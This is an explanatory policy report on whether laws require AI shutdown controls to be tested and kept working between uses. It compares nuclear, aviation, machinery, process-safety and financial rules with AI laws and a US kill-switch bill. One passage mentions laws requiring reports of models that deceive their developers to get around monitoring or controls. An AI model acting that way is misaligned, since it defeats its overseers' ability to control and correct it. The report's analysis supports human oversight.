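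Changes to the system are just as much of a problem. Over 25 years of monthly tests, the developer would have replaced the model and most of the software around it many times, so the 299 passes would come from a series of different systems. If the changes were small, older passes are still some evidence that the current control works, but no simple formula shows how much.

Short runs of tests are still useful. A failed test reveals a fault that someone can repair, and a few passes can show that a control works in the conditions tested, which the Tokyo Stock Exchange did not know about its backup disk device. But a few passes can't support a claim of high reliability without other evidence, such as a careful analysis of how the control could fail.

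### What nuclear emergency generators show

A company with hundreds of similar controls can gather this evidence much faster. US nuclear plants have done this with their emergency diesel generators, which stand idle until a plant loses outside power and must then start, take on the electrical load and keep running. *System Study* (Ma, 2025), an analysis for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives the record for 93 reactors.

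| Generator record, 2024 | Count | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Failed to start | 8 in 3,828 attempts | 0.21% |
| Started but failed to take the load or run at first | 9 in 3,325 attempts | 0.27% |
| Stopped during further running | 6 in 7,589 hours | 0.08% per hour |
| Out of service for tests or maintenance | 25,772 hours | About 1.4% of the time |

The annual number of start failures varies a lot because failures are so rare, ranging from 4 (in 2019, 2020 and 2022) to 19 (in 2011). Even with nearly 4,000 starts a year, one year with few failures is weak evidence of improvement.

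A generator was about seven times as likely to be out of service as to fail to start. In the simple formula, undetected faults and testing contribute equally to unavailability at the best test interval. The data can't show whether the plants test more often than that, because the time out of service includes repairs and other maintenance as well as tests. But they do show that a calculation which counts only undetected faults can leave out the largest part of the unavailability.

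A generator also has to keep running after it starts, which is harder. At the 2024 rate, a generator that has to run for a whole day has about a 1.8 per cent chance of stopping during the last 23 hours. Including the other three rows, the chance that a given generator is unavailable or fails at some point during the day is nearly 4 per cent. Similarly, an earlier model used as a fallback for an AI system may answer one test request but fail after every customer has been using it for a day.

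These generators offer a rough check on the standard formula. *Enhanced Component Performance Study* (Ma, 2023) counted 234 of them in the plants' emergency power systems. They started 3,868 times in 2022, or about once every 530 hours for each generator. A scheduled test comes at the end of an idle interval, when the probability of failure is λT, twice the average over the interval. The study gives a reference probability of 0.22 per cent for failing to start, which implies a λ of about 4 per million hours if all of these faults develop while the generator is idle. That is close to the 5 per million used in the examples above, though starting an engine also stresses it and may cause some of the failures.

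More than 95 per cent of the demands on these generators are typically tests, so the record might say little about real emergencies. Ma's 2023 study therefore looked separately at the occasions from 2003 to 2022 when a generator had to respond to a real loss of voltage:

| Response to a real loss of voltage | Demands or hours | Failures expected | Failures observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 597 | 1.3 | 0 |
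| Take the load | 347 | 1.1 | 1 |
| Keep running | 5,346 hours | 6.3 | 4 |

This is good evidence that the tests predict real performance. They probably do so because they closely resemble real use, in that the engine starts, takes a load and runs. But by the same reasoning as for the 299 passes, 597 starts without a failure can support only a claim that fewer than 0.5 per cent fail.

Some generators were also much less reliable than the industry average. The seven supplied by two manufacturers failed 63 times, compared with about 21 failures expected at the average rate. Generators of any make were unlikely to recover quickly after failing. Ma's study classed about 14 of every 15 failures as unrecoverable.

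Data on pairs of generators support the warning about common-cause failures, but the effect is smaller than in the example with β at 10 per cent. Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, estimated that a shared cause stops both generators in a pair from starting on 1.3 to 3.2 of every 100,000 demands. Independent failures would stop both on about 0.5 of every 100,000. Shared-cause failures are only about 1 per cent of all start failures, but they disable the pair several times as often as independent failures would.

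Even this large industry has little evidence about such rare events. Degonish's data on start failures contain one case in which a shared cause disabled two generators, and about 145 independent failures. The estimate combines that case with experience from other types of equipment, and it ranges from 1.3 to 3.2 depending on what the analyst assumes about how plants staggered their tests. When a US plant finds one generator inoperable, it must check the other within 24 hours.

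Ordinary standby generators have a less reassuring record. *Reliability of emergency and standby diesel generators*, an analysis from the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory, covers the smaller machines that serve hospitals, airports and military bases. It concludes that the usual reliability measures are inadequate for predicting how these generators perform when the grid fails. There is even less evidence for predicting whether a developer's shutdown script will work, since there is only one of it and the system it has to stop keeps changing.

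## What do established safety rules require between uses?

Several industries already have legal duties that cover safety controls between uses. The rules differ in whom they bind, how often they require testing, and whether they allow work to continue while a control is broken. Regulators wrote most of them for physical equipment, but the financial rules cover software.

### Machinery: a stop that is always available

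EU machinery law has some of the strictest wording. Directive 2006/42/EC requires most machines to have an emergency stop, and the stop function "must be available and operational at all times, regardless of the operating mode" (EUR-Lex, 2019). Regulation (EU) 2023/1230, which replaces the Directive on January 20, 2027, keeps that requirement, changing only "must" to "shall" (EUR-Lex). Both laws exempt hand-held machines and machines that an emergency stop would not make safer.

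The "at all times" duty falls on the manufacturer and concerns how it designs and builds the machine, not how the machine is maintained over its working life. A manufacturer breaks the rule if the stop button doesn't work in one of the machine's operating modes, but has probably complied if the button works on delivery and seizes up ten years later because the factory never serviced it.

The Regulation does require the manufacturer to make upkeep possible. Users must be able to test the safety functions where applicable, and the manufacturer must supply any special equipment they need to do so and, where appropriate, a description of the test. The manufacturer's instructions must also cover preventive maintenance. The supplier of the Buncefield switch never explained the padlock, so it would not have met a rule like this one. Neither law sets a test interval for the emergency stop.

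Both laws also require a machine's protective devices to either remain fully effective or give a stop command, which makes some dormant failures impossible to overlook. If the sensor on a safety gate breaks, for example, the machine should stop. Someone will then repair the sensor because nobody can work until it is fixed.

The Regulation requires a log of safety software versions uploaded after a machine goes on sale. The log must cover five years from each upload, and national authorities can ask to see it. If a machine's behaviour evolves by itself, its control system must also record data on safety-related decisions, and that data must be available for a year.

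National market surveillance authorities enforce these rules. They can order a manufacturer to correct a fault, and if the manufacturer doesn't, they can have the machine withdrawn or recalled. They can also act against a machine that meets every requirement but is still dangerous. Each member state sets its own penalties and has until October 20, 2026, to notify the European Commission of them.

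These rules will matter for AI systems built into machines. In July 2026, an EU law known as the Digital Omnibus moved the Machinery Regulation to a list of products that the EU AI Act leaves largely to their own sector's law (*What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*). Only a few articles of the AI Act apply directly to high-risk AI in those products (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). According to a Northern Ireland Assembly document, the Omnibus also amends the Machinery Regulation to integrate the AI Act's requirements better. For a factory robot run by AI, the duty to have a working emergency stop will therefore come mainly from machinery law.

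In Britain, *The Provision and Use of Work Equipment Regulations 1998* (1998) require every employer to keep work equipment "in an efficient state, in efficient working order and in good repair" after it is delivered. They use the same words for guards and protection devices. They also require stop controls and emergency stops where appropriate. Because these controls are part of the equipment, the employer must maintain them too.

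The regulations require employers to make control systems safe only "so far as is reasonably practicable", but they don't limit the maintenance duty in this way. The University of York's *Maintenance / inspection of work equipment* therefore calls it an absolute duty. It is a duty of result, so a company breaches it if the equipment doesn't work, even if the company took reasonable steps to maintain it. Those steps would be enough under a duty of effort.

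The inspection rules are more flexible. If equipment is exposed to conditions that could make it deteriorate dangerously, the employer must inspect it "at suitable intervals" and again after any exceptional event that might have made it unsafe. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which enforces the regulations in factories and some other workplaces, advises employers in its *Equipment and machinery frequently asked questions (FAQs)* to base inspections on a risk assessment and concentrate on safety-critical features. The regulations set no specific deadline for repairs, requiring only that inspections allow employers to remedy deterioration "in good time".

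The record-keeping rule is weak because an employer has to keep an inspection result only until it records the next one. That is enough to show that someone inspected the equipment recently, but not that the same part has failed four times in a row. At Buncefield, the best warning available was the gauge's history of sticking.

### Nuclear plants: repair in time or shut down

Technical specifications set the conditions under which a US nuclear reactor may run. They are an appendix to the reactor's operating licence (Lochbaum, 2013, *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*), so a plant that breaks them breaks its licence.

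*Technical specifications*, a US federal regulation, sets out what a nuclear reactor's specifications must contain. The most important part for standby controls is the "limiting conditions for operation", which define the lowest level of function or performance that equipment must have for the plant to run safely. If a reactor no longer meets one of these conditions, its operator must shut it down or take the remedial action that the specifications permit until the reactor meets the condition again.

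Suppose a plant has two emergency generators, either of which could supply the power it needs, and one fails a test. The plant could still cope with a loss of outside power, but it no longer meets its limiting condition because, as the NRC has explained, these conditions generally require all redundant safety components to be operable. The NRC's standard specifications then give the operator 72 hours to repair the generator, although many plants have permission to take longer.

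If the operator misses the deadline, it must shut the reactor down in stages. The NRC's *Limiting Conditions for Operation*, an older set of specifications, has a general rule for situations that the individual conditions don't cover. Under that rule, the plant must reach hot shutdown (the nuclear reaction has stopped but the cooling system is still hot) within 8 hours and cold shutdown within the next 30.

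The rules allow time for repairs partly because shutting down has its own risks. A shutdown changes conditions throughout the plant and relies on other equipment to remove the remaining heat. The federal regulation is most explicit about this problem for plants that reprocess nuclear fuel. If such a plant exceeds a safety limit, its operator may have to shut down the process, unless doing so would further reduce the margin of safety.

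Allowing time for repairs is also reasonable because an emergency is unlikely to come during a short impairment. If a developer has to close its hosted model in an emergency once in ten years, and that emergency is equally likely to come at any time, a 72-hour impairment has about a 1 in 1,200 chance of overlapping with it. The chance is higher if impairments and emergencies tend to occur together. For example, a major new release might both break the script that closes the model and cause the emergency.

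A repair deadline does little good without regular tests. In the older specifications, the time allowed for repair starts when the fault is discovered, so it never starts for an operator that never looks for faults. With yearly tests, a broken control has been out of order for about six months on average when the fault is found, and a 72-hour deadline limits only the three days after that. A repair deadline on its own even gives a company a reason not to test. To avoid this, the technical specifications also make tests, calibrations and inspections compulsory, under what they call surveillance requirements.

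If an automatic safety system does not work as required, the operator must also notify the NRC, find the cause and record what it did to prevent a recurrence. Operators of power reactors must formally report some events and keep the related records for three years afterwards. If a reactor exceeds one of its safety limits, which protect the barriers against a release of radioactivity, it may not restart until the NRC authorises it.

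A separate regulation, the Maintenance Rule, is meant to make operators monitor whether their maintenance programmes remain effective, so that safety equipment can perform its function, according to the NRC's *Operating Reactor Maintenance Effectiveness*. The monitoring must cover all safety equipment. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC’s Nuclear Maintenance Rule* defends this requirement as a way to stop plants from concentrating on the latest problem while the next one develops unnoticed.

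The Maintenance Rule also covers the protection that plants lose during testing. According to the NRC's *Assessing and Managing Risk Before Maintenance Activities at Nuclear Power Plants*, an operator must assess and manage the added risk before starting any maintenance, including tests. The NRC proposed this requirement in *Monitoring the Effectiveness of Maintenance at Nuclear Power Plants* (1998), which addressed the cumulative effect of all the equipment out of service at once, since this can be dangerous even when each impairment is acceptable on its own.

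*10 C.F.R. § 53.715*, part of a newer set of US licensing rules for commercial reactors, requires operators to evaluate their monitoring and preventive maintenance at least every 24 months. They must balance preventing failures against keeping equipment in service, the trade-off behind the formula for the best test interval.

### Aircraft: a limit on hidden faults

In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a rule on dormant failures, which it calls latent failures. The rule, *System Safety Assessments*, applies to the design of large aircraft. Manufacturers must eliminate significant latent failures as far as practical. Where they can't, they must minimise how long such a failure can stay hidden.

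The rule is strictest where two failures could together destroy the aircraft and either could stay hidden for more than one flight. The manufacturer must then show that adding another layer of protection is impractical. It must also show that, with one hidden fault already present, a catastrophe would still be remote, which FAA guidance puts at roughly 1 in 100,000 per flight hour or less. The total probability of the hidden faults that could combine with a given visible failure must not exceed 1 in 1,000.

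This last limit largely determines how often someone has to check for the fault. If a hidden fault arises once per million flight hours, its probability reaches the limit of 1 in 1,000 after 1,000 hours without a check, or after 100 hours if the fault arises ten times as often.

The manufacturer lists the necessary checks in an FAA-approved section of the maintenance instructions. Airlines may not fly the aircraft unless they have carried out these checks at the stated intervals, and they must keep records of each aircraft's inspection status. The duty passes from the manufacturer, which calculated the risk, to the airline, which can't lengthen the intervals on its own even if the last ten checks found no faults.

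An airline can sometimes fly with a known fault under an FAA-approved minimum equipment list, which names the items that may be out of order and any precautions the crew must take. Many items on the list have a repair deadline of 3, 10 or 120 days, depending on their category. Equipment that is necessary for safe flight and isn't on the list must work before the aircraft takes off. As in nuclear power, engineers and regulators decide in advance which faults can wait, so the crew doesn't have to make that decision with a full aircraft and a late departure.

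### Process plants: the company sets the interval

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety rule for plants that handle large quantities of dangerous chemicals. The rule's mechanical integrity section covers emergency shutdown systems, relief valves, alarms and interlocks, among other equipment. Employers must write maintenance procedures, train maintenance workers, and inspect and test the equipment.

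The rule requires employers to test as often as the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice call for, without giving an interval in months. They must test more often if their own experience shows that they need to. A valve that has stuck twice may therefore need more frequent tests than an identical valve that has never stuck. For each test, the employer must record the date, the tester's name, the equipment, what the test involved and the result.

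OSHA's rule requires the employer to correct equipment that is outside acceptable limits before further use. However, the plant can keep running while the employer makes the repair "in a safe and timely manner", as long as the employer takes the steps necessary for safe operation in the meantime. This is about what the nuclear specifications allow, but without a fixed deadline. The employer first judges what is timely, and an OSHA inspector may not see that judgement until much later.

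The international standard IEC 61511 specifies much of what OSHA leaves open. A company sets a target probability of failure on demand for each automatic safety function, then chooses a proof-test interval that meets it. If the company finds a dangerous fault, it must compensate, such as by posting an operator to watch the pressure. If that would not keep the process safe, the company must bring the process to a safe state. The standard has no enforcer of its own, but regulators can treat it as evidence of good practice.

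IEC 61511 also requires the company to carry out a full proof test after a change to the program that runs a safety function, unless a review and partial testing show that the change was correct. Engineers rarely change such programs, so the rule adds little work in a chemical plant. However, it covers only the safety program itself. The insurer in the hosted-model example broke its payment cut-off by changing something else, so it would have needed to follow a broader rule to catch the fault.

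### Finance: yearly tests of software

Financial firms have the closest equivalent to an AI shutdown control. Under Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589, usually called RTS 6, firms that trade by algorithm must have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel immediately any or all of their unexecuted orders at any or all trading venues. Such a control could have helped Knight Capital, although it would not have reversed the trades that had already gone through.

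A firm must review its trading systems and controls every year. It must also test that the controls, including the kill function, can withstand heavy order flows and market stress. The tests include running the system with twice the highest number of messages it handled in the previous six months. Testing under heavy load is more useful than testing under light load because a firm will probably need to cancel its orders when the system is busy.

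The firm's risk managers write up the results in a validation report. The firm's internal auditors, if it has any, check the report, senior managers approve it, and the firm has to fix the deficiencies identified in it. National financial regulators enforce the rules. RTS 6 does not set a repair deadline or give firms permission to trade until the repair is done. On a plain reading, a firm whose kill function is broken is already in breach, because it can no longer cancel its orders immediately.

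Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), the US rule for stock exchanges and other central parts of the market, relies more on procedure. It requires them to have written policies "reasonably designed" to keep their systems resilient, and to aim to restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption. The rule largely requires effort, so an exchange whose backup fails hasn't necessarily broken it.

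Regulation SCI requires each exchange to test its backup arrangements with selected member firms at least once every 12 months. The Tokyo outage showed why member firms need to take part, since repairing the exchange's own equipment would not have been enough to reopen trading. After a serious system problem, the exchange must begin corrective action, notify the SEC immediately and follow up in writing within 24 hours. It must generally keep its records for five years.

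The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and most other financial firms since January 2025. At least once a year, firms must test their plans for keeping their computer systems running and recovering them after a failure. They must also test these plans after any substantive change to systems that support critical or important functions. Except at the smallest firms, the tests must include switching from the main system to the backup.

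DORA requires firms to rank and fix the problems their tests reveal, but sets no general deadline. If the insurer in the hosted-model example is based in the EU, it is probably already subject to these rules. If its claims agents support a critical function, it has to test its continuity plans for them every year, whatever the AI Act requires.

### Which rules suit software that changes daily

#### The test interval

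A yearly test is easy to enforce because an inspector only has to check the dates. It may be enough for a control that changes slowly, but software can change thousands of times in a year.

Setting the interval by risk is difficult for a developer because the methods in aviation and process safety require a failure rate. Engineers estimate that rate from many similar parts in similar conditions, but a developer has only one closing script. The aviation limit of 1 in 1,000 would also be very demanding if applied to changes instead of flight hours. With the 0.1 per cent chance of breakage per change assumed earlier, a single change would reach the limit, so the developer would have to test the shutdown path after every change. This is realistic only if the test is automatic.

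The best model for software is DORA, which sets a maximum interval between tests and requires extra tests after substantive changes. British employers must similarly inspect equipment after exceptional events. Deciding which changes are substantive is difficult. Knight Capital's programmers, for example, moved a counter and probably thought of it as tidying up. A developer could rely less on such judgements by running a quick automatic test after every change and the full test after larger changes and on a fixed date.

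#### Result or effort

A duty of result seems harsh for software. The error behind Cloudflare's outage had been in its code for many years, and under a strict version of the British rule the company would have been in breach all that time without knowing it. But a duty of effort lets a company comply by producing documents, and regulators often know too little about its systems to judge whether its efforts were reasonable. Only the company can find the fault, and a duty of result gives it a reason to keep looking after it has followed the written procedure.

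The nuclear approach offers a partial solution, because it defines the minimum performance a control must have. For a hosted model, the requirement could be that the developer can close the service to every customer within ten minutes, even when the cloud host's login service is down. Engineers could rewrite the closing script every week without making the requirement outdated, and a timed test would clearly show whether the script still met it. The requirement would cover only the conditions it mentions, so someone would still have to anticipate problems such as the login failure.

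The EU machinery rule applies less well to AI, because it was written for products that a manufacturer finishes and hands over. A developer can replace a hosted model long after the insurer starts using it, and the insurer can change its agents without asking the developer. A duty that applies mainly at the point of sale would not cover most of the changes that break shutdown controls. The requirement to log versions of safety software is more useful, because it lets an investigator compare the date of a fault with the date of a change.

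Machinery law also calls for the stop controls on machines that work together to stop all related equipment that may be dangerous if it keeps running. For a production line, one manufacturer or installer can usually arrange this. In the hosted-model example, no single party can, because the insurer controls the agents and the developer controls the model.

#### Operating during an impairment

The rule to repair in time or stop operating can work for AI, with some changes. Where stopping is itself dangerous, as with a hospital's triage software, the operator might need to have nurses and checklists ready before the repair deadline.

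The length of the deadline is harder to transfer. A nuclear plant can run for 72 hours with a broken generator largely because it has another one. A developer whose only shutdown script is broken has no such backup, so a 72-hour allowance would leave the model running for three days without a tested way to shut it down. A sensible rule might allow 72 hours only if the developer arranges a substitute, such as staff at the cloud host who are ready to switch off the servers. Otherwise, the developer would have to stop the model much sooner, while ordinary ways of stopping it still work.

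Engineers can often repair software faster than a diesel engine. If a recent change broke the script, they may be able to undo the change within the hour, so a deadline of several days would often be longer than necessary.

The nuclear and aviation deadlines also depend on a regulator that approved them before anything went wrong. A developer that sets its own deadline can extend it when it falls due, which is when the developer has the most to lose by stopping. Someone also has to know about all the impairments at once, as the Maintenance Rule's risk assessment requires. For example, the developer's closing script might be under repair in the same week that the insurer's payment cut-off is disabled. Each company could be within its own deadline without knowing that the other's control is out of service.

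#### The rules compared

| Regime | Duty | Test interval | If the control is broken | Records | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery law | Manufacturer must build an emergency stop that is available at all times | None set | Authorities can order correction, withdrawal or recall | Safety software versions for 5 years (from 2027) | National market surveillance authorities |
| UK work equipment rules | Employer must keep equipment in working order | "Suitable" intervals, and after exceptional events | Remedy in good time | Latest inspection result | Mainly HSE |
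| US nuclear technical specifications | Operator must keep listed equipment operable | Set in each plant's specifications | Repair in the permitted time or shut down | Records behind event reports for 3 years | NRC |
| US Maintenance Rule | Operator must monitor whether maintenance works | Evaluation at least every 24 months | Correct the equipment or the maintenance | No separate retention period | NRC |
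| US rules for large aircraft | Manufacturer must limit hidden faults; airline must carry out the checks | Set by the probability of failure | Repair before flight, unless the approved list allows a delay | Inspection status of each aircraft | FAA |
| US process safety rule | Employer must inspect and test safety equipment | Set by good practice and experience | Repair before further use, or promptly with interim protection | Date, tester, equipment, method and result | OSHA |
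| IEC 61511 | Company must meet a target probability of failure | Calculated from the target; also after program changes | Compensate or go to a safe state | Test results | None of its own |
| RTS 6 (EU trading firms) | Firm must be able to cancel all open orders immediately | Yearly | Remedy; no deadline set | Yearly validation report | National financial regulators |
| Regulation SCI (US exchanges) | Exchange must have policies reasonably designed for resilience | Yearly | Begin correction and notify the SEC immediately | Generally 5 years | SEC |
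| DORA (EU financial firms) | Firm must have and test continuity plans | Yearly, and after substantive changes | Rank and remedy; no general deadline | Activities before and during disruptions | Financial supervisors |

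## Do AI laws require shutdown controls to be kept working?

Most AI laws don't require a shutdown control. The few that do mainly cover whether the control exists and who may use it, so companies and courts have to infer any duty to keep it working between uses. Some proposals are more explicit, and two called for regular tests or exercises.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act applies its strictest rules to "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort emergency patients. Article 14(4)(e) requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", and that the system then stop in a safe state. The provider, the company that places the system on the market, must build in this capability.

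The rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus delayed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Systems used in listed areas such as lending now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into regulated products have until August 2, 2028.

Fallbacks are optional under the Act. Article 15(4) requires robustness, but Perez points out that providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans. A provider could therefore comply without any fallback, and would then have no fallback to maintain.

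After the sale, the provider must still monitor the system's performance throughout its lifetime, partly with data from deployers, and check that it still complies with the Act (Article 72). A provider with reason to think a system doesn't comply must immediately correct, disable, withdraw or recall it (Article 20).

Under Article 26, the deployer must assign people to oversee the system, monitor it according to the provider's instructions and keep its logs. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, it must suspend use and inform the authorities and the provider or distributor.

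### Does that add up to a duty to maintain the stop?

Suppose a bank buys a high-risk credit system, and a software update disables the stop button a year later. The system no longer meets Article 14 because the bank's staff cannot interrupt it. Once the provider has reason to suspect this, Article 20 requires the provider to act. The text therefore implies fairly directly a duty to repair a known fault.

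The EU AI Act can be read as requiring periodic tests of the stop button, though it doesn't mention them. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, which suggests that the button has to keep working after the system is sold. Article 72 requires the provider to keep checking compliance, and the system's everyday outputs can't show whether an idle button works. The provider can only find out if someone presses the button, or at least runs a realistic test of what pressing it would do.

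There are good arguments against this reading. Article 14 governs how providers design systems. Perez notes that two further provisions, meant to put it into practice, require providers to cover the oversight measures in the technical documentation and the instructions for use, but that both take effect before deployment. EU rules for trading firms and banks also explicitly require yearly tests, as the previous section described, and nothing comparable appears in the AI Act's provisions on stopping. A company facing a fine could reasonably object that these provisions do not require any tests.

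The duties to act also depend on what a company knows. Article 20 applies when the provider has "reason to consider" that something is wrong, and Article 26 uses the same words for the deployer. A provider that never tests the button may never have such a reason. A repair deadline without compulsory tests has the same weakness, and these duties also lack a deadline.

The Act probably obliges providers to repair a stop control that they know is broken. It is uncertain whether they must also look for faults, and no court has settled the question because the rules haven't started to apply. Even if a court found a duty to test, these articles don't specify how often providers would have to do it.

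For deployers, the instructions for use may matter more than the Act's wording. If the provider's instructions call for a monthly test of the stop control, a bank that skips the test is hardly monitoring the system on the basis of those instructions. A provider could therefore create a fairly clear duty to test with little effort, because the deployer would do the testing.

The Act also does little to make companies report faults in idle controls. Providers must report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days in some cases, but a fault in an idle control would not normally count as a serious incident because it hasn't harmed anyone yet. A deployer must tell the authorities if it suspends the system because of the fault, but it will only do that if it knows about the fault.

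### The hosted model under EU law

The developer in the hosted-model example sells a general-purpose model, which Article 14 doesn't directly cover. The European Commission can instead require the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer doesn't comply, the Commission can fine it up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This gives the developer a reason to keep its closing script working, but nobody checks beforehand that it does.

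Developers that sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models must manage the risk of humans losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model." They also promise to withhold or withdraw a model whose risks are not acceptable. But as Perez observes, each developer decides for itself whether its risks are acceptable.

The insurer's claims agents may also fall outside the stop requirement, because handling claims is probably not a high-risk use. Pricing health insurance is a high-risk use, so if the insurer adapted the same model for that purpose, it could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to supply the stop. The developer would still run the model and might owe the insurer information and technical access, but Perez notes that under the Act this help is for proving that the system complies, not for stopping it. The duty to supply the stop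 can therefore pass to the company that is less able to carry it out.

### How Montana dropped its yearly test

An early draft of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (SB 212, 2025) came close to explicitly requiring that shutdown controls be kept working. If an AI system fully or partly controlled critical infrastructure, the deployer would have had to be able to disable the AI's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. The deployer would also have had to "implement, annually review, and test" a risk management policy that included a fallback to let the facility keep running without the AI.

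Even this wording would have required the deployer only to test a policy, so a company might have argued that having managers talk through the plan was enough. Discussion alone would have been weak evidence that the facility could run without the AI, which the policy was meant to ensure.

The Montana Legislature removed all of this before passing the Act. The deployer now has to develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system, and consider guidance from a recognised framework. One framework that the Act names, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls for mechanisms to deactivate AI systems, but the deployer only has to consider that guidance. A plan that the deployer prepared under federal requirements is also enough, whether or not it includes a shutdown.

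The final Act also covers fewer systems. The draft applied to any AI system that controlled critical infrastructure, but the Act applies only if the system makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". The Act doesn't define that term, so lawyers could argue about whether software that adjusts the pressure in a gas pipeline makes consequential decisions or merely carries them out.

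The shutdown duty fit poorly with the Act's main purpose, which is to protect people's right to own and use computers from government restrictions. Such restrictions need a compelling government interest. The draft listed the ability to shut down AI in critical infrastructure as one such interest, but the final version replaced it with the existence of a risk management policy. The list is open-ended, so Montana could still require working shutdown controls in future, but its lawyers could no longer argue that the Act itself lists shutdown as a compelling interest.

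Perez examined AI laws in California, Colorado, New York, Texas and Utah, along with thirteen chatbot laws in twelve states, and found only one binding stop requirement, which concerns the labelling of AI-made content. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, require developers to report critical safety incidents, including cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls. A shutdown script that simply fails in a test would probably not qualify.

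### Seven of forty instruments

Perez reviewed these state laws in a wider survey of forty instruments, including laws, international principles, technical standards and company policies. He found binding stop requirements in seven.

| Instrument | Who must stop what |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers build in a stop; deployers suspend risky use; authorities can order withdrawal or recall |
| Korea's Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization | Companies obey a government request for an emergency shutdown |
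| Vietnam's Law on Artificial Intelligence | Developers and providers fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident |
| Korea's Framework Act on AI | Companies obey an order to end a violation |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers stop illegal content; regulators can suspend a service |
| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers limit or stop a service that has a major security threat |
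| California's AI Transparency Act | Providers revoke the licence of a customer that disables the labelling of AI-made content |

Only the first three are about stopping an AI system in operation. The others are about ending a service, a flow of content or one customer's use. Under the California law, for example, the provider has 96 hours to revoke a customer's licence, and the system keeps running for everyone else.

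Thirteen of the forty instruments are the state chatbot laws, which have much in common. Counting them as one would make the proportion seven of 28. The survey leaves out laws about older activities that now involve AI, such as vehicle codes, so it doesn't show how far general safety law already covers AI systems.

Perez mainly asks who can stop an AI system, not who must maintain the means of stopping it. But he reproduces the stopping provisions of all seven instruments, and none of those provisions requires anyone to test a control between uses.

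Korea's older law can require a company to use an emergency shutdown, but not to build one. The head of any central government agency can ask a company to activate a shutdown to prevent imminent harm to people, and the company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the science minister can only recommend that companies build the control. If a broken control counts as good cause, which is unclear, a company could use its own neglect as a defence.

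Korea's newer law, in force since January 2026, requires companies to manage risks throughout an AI system's life and respond to safety accidents. Perez notes that these duties presuppose an ability to stop the system, but the law never requires companies to have one. It does provide for funding research into how an emergency shutdown could work.

Vietnam's law took effect on March 1, 2026, and Perez considers its division of responsibility for stopping AI systems the most complete of any national instrument in the survey. After a serious incident, developers and providers must "promptly" fix, suspend or recall the system, and government agencies can require a suspension. A company can't promptly suspend a system if the control for doing so is broken, so the law implies some upkeep. But a failure to maintain the control would be discovered only after an incident, when it is too late to test.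 Companies whose systems were already running when the law took effect have until March 2027 to comply, or September 2027 in healthcare, education and finance.

China's 2026 rules come closer to requiring preparation because they call for an emergency response plan. They also require security measures for when a service is discontinued. An emergency plan is a useful start, but a company can have one for years without testing it.

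US federal policy does even less. Neither the June 2026 executive order on AI nor the voluntary accord that executives of six AI companies signed in September provides for stopping a running system.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

California was the first state to attempt a broad shutdown duty. SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able "to promptly enact a full shutdown" of training, the model itself and any modified versions under the developer's control. Developers would also have had to state in advance when they would use the shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The governor vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024.

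The closest current equivalent is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill numbered H.R. 9917. Representative Ted Lieu introduced it on July 23, 2026, with one co-sponsor, and the House referred it to a subcommittee on cybersecurity. It had not become law by early October.

The bill covers companies that sell access to AI systems through a hosted service or similar means and earned at least $500 million from such systems in the previous calendar year. The systems themselves must have taken more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. Within 90 days of the bill's passage, and every year after that, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to "maintain a technical capability" to do four things:

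- stop the model from producing output
- end users' access
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use
- shut the system down

The bill's word "maintain" is stronger than anything in Article 14 of the EU AI Act. A company whose closing script worked in January but has been broken since March is not maintaining the ability to close its service. The bill makes no exception for companies that took reasonable care, so on its face this is a duty of result.

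However, the bill doesn't mention testing. The yearly rule could require it, and the Secretary could argue that nobody can maintain a capability without checking it. A company might reply that the bill authorises a rule about capabilities and incident reports but not about tests. Congress could avoid this dispute by adding a sentence about testing to the bill. The bill also calls for published standards on shutting systems down, which might well cover testing, but those standards would be voluntary.

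The government could order a company to act only after a serious incident, such as one in which a system caused at least ten deaths or interfered with a lawful instruction to shut it down. It would have to verify compliance only after the company confirmed that it had carried out the order. Before such an incident, officials could use their general powers to investigate companies and subpoena documents, but they would not have to. They could request test records, but these would not exist if the company had not run tests.

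The bill's reporting rule would not reveal many dormant failures either. Companies would have 15 days to report a serious incident, but a script that has stopped working without anyone noticing would not count as one.

### Does the 30-day clause discourage testing?

Penalties under the Kill Switch Act could reach $2 million a day for a violation, or $20 million a day for breaking the rules on emergency orders. But a technical defect would not count as a violation if the company fixed it within 30 days of discovering it.

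Suppose this clause did not exist and the maximum penalty applied from the day a control broke. A company that tested once a year would take about six months on average to find a fault and could owe $365 million. If it tested monthly, it would take about 15 days and could owe $30 million, a reduction of more than 90 per cent.

With the clause, both companies would owe nothing if they repaired the control within 30 days of discovering the fault. A company that never tested its control would also owe nothing if it met that deadline, because the 30 days would not start until it discovered the fault. The clause therefore removes most of the financial reward for finding faults early.

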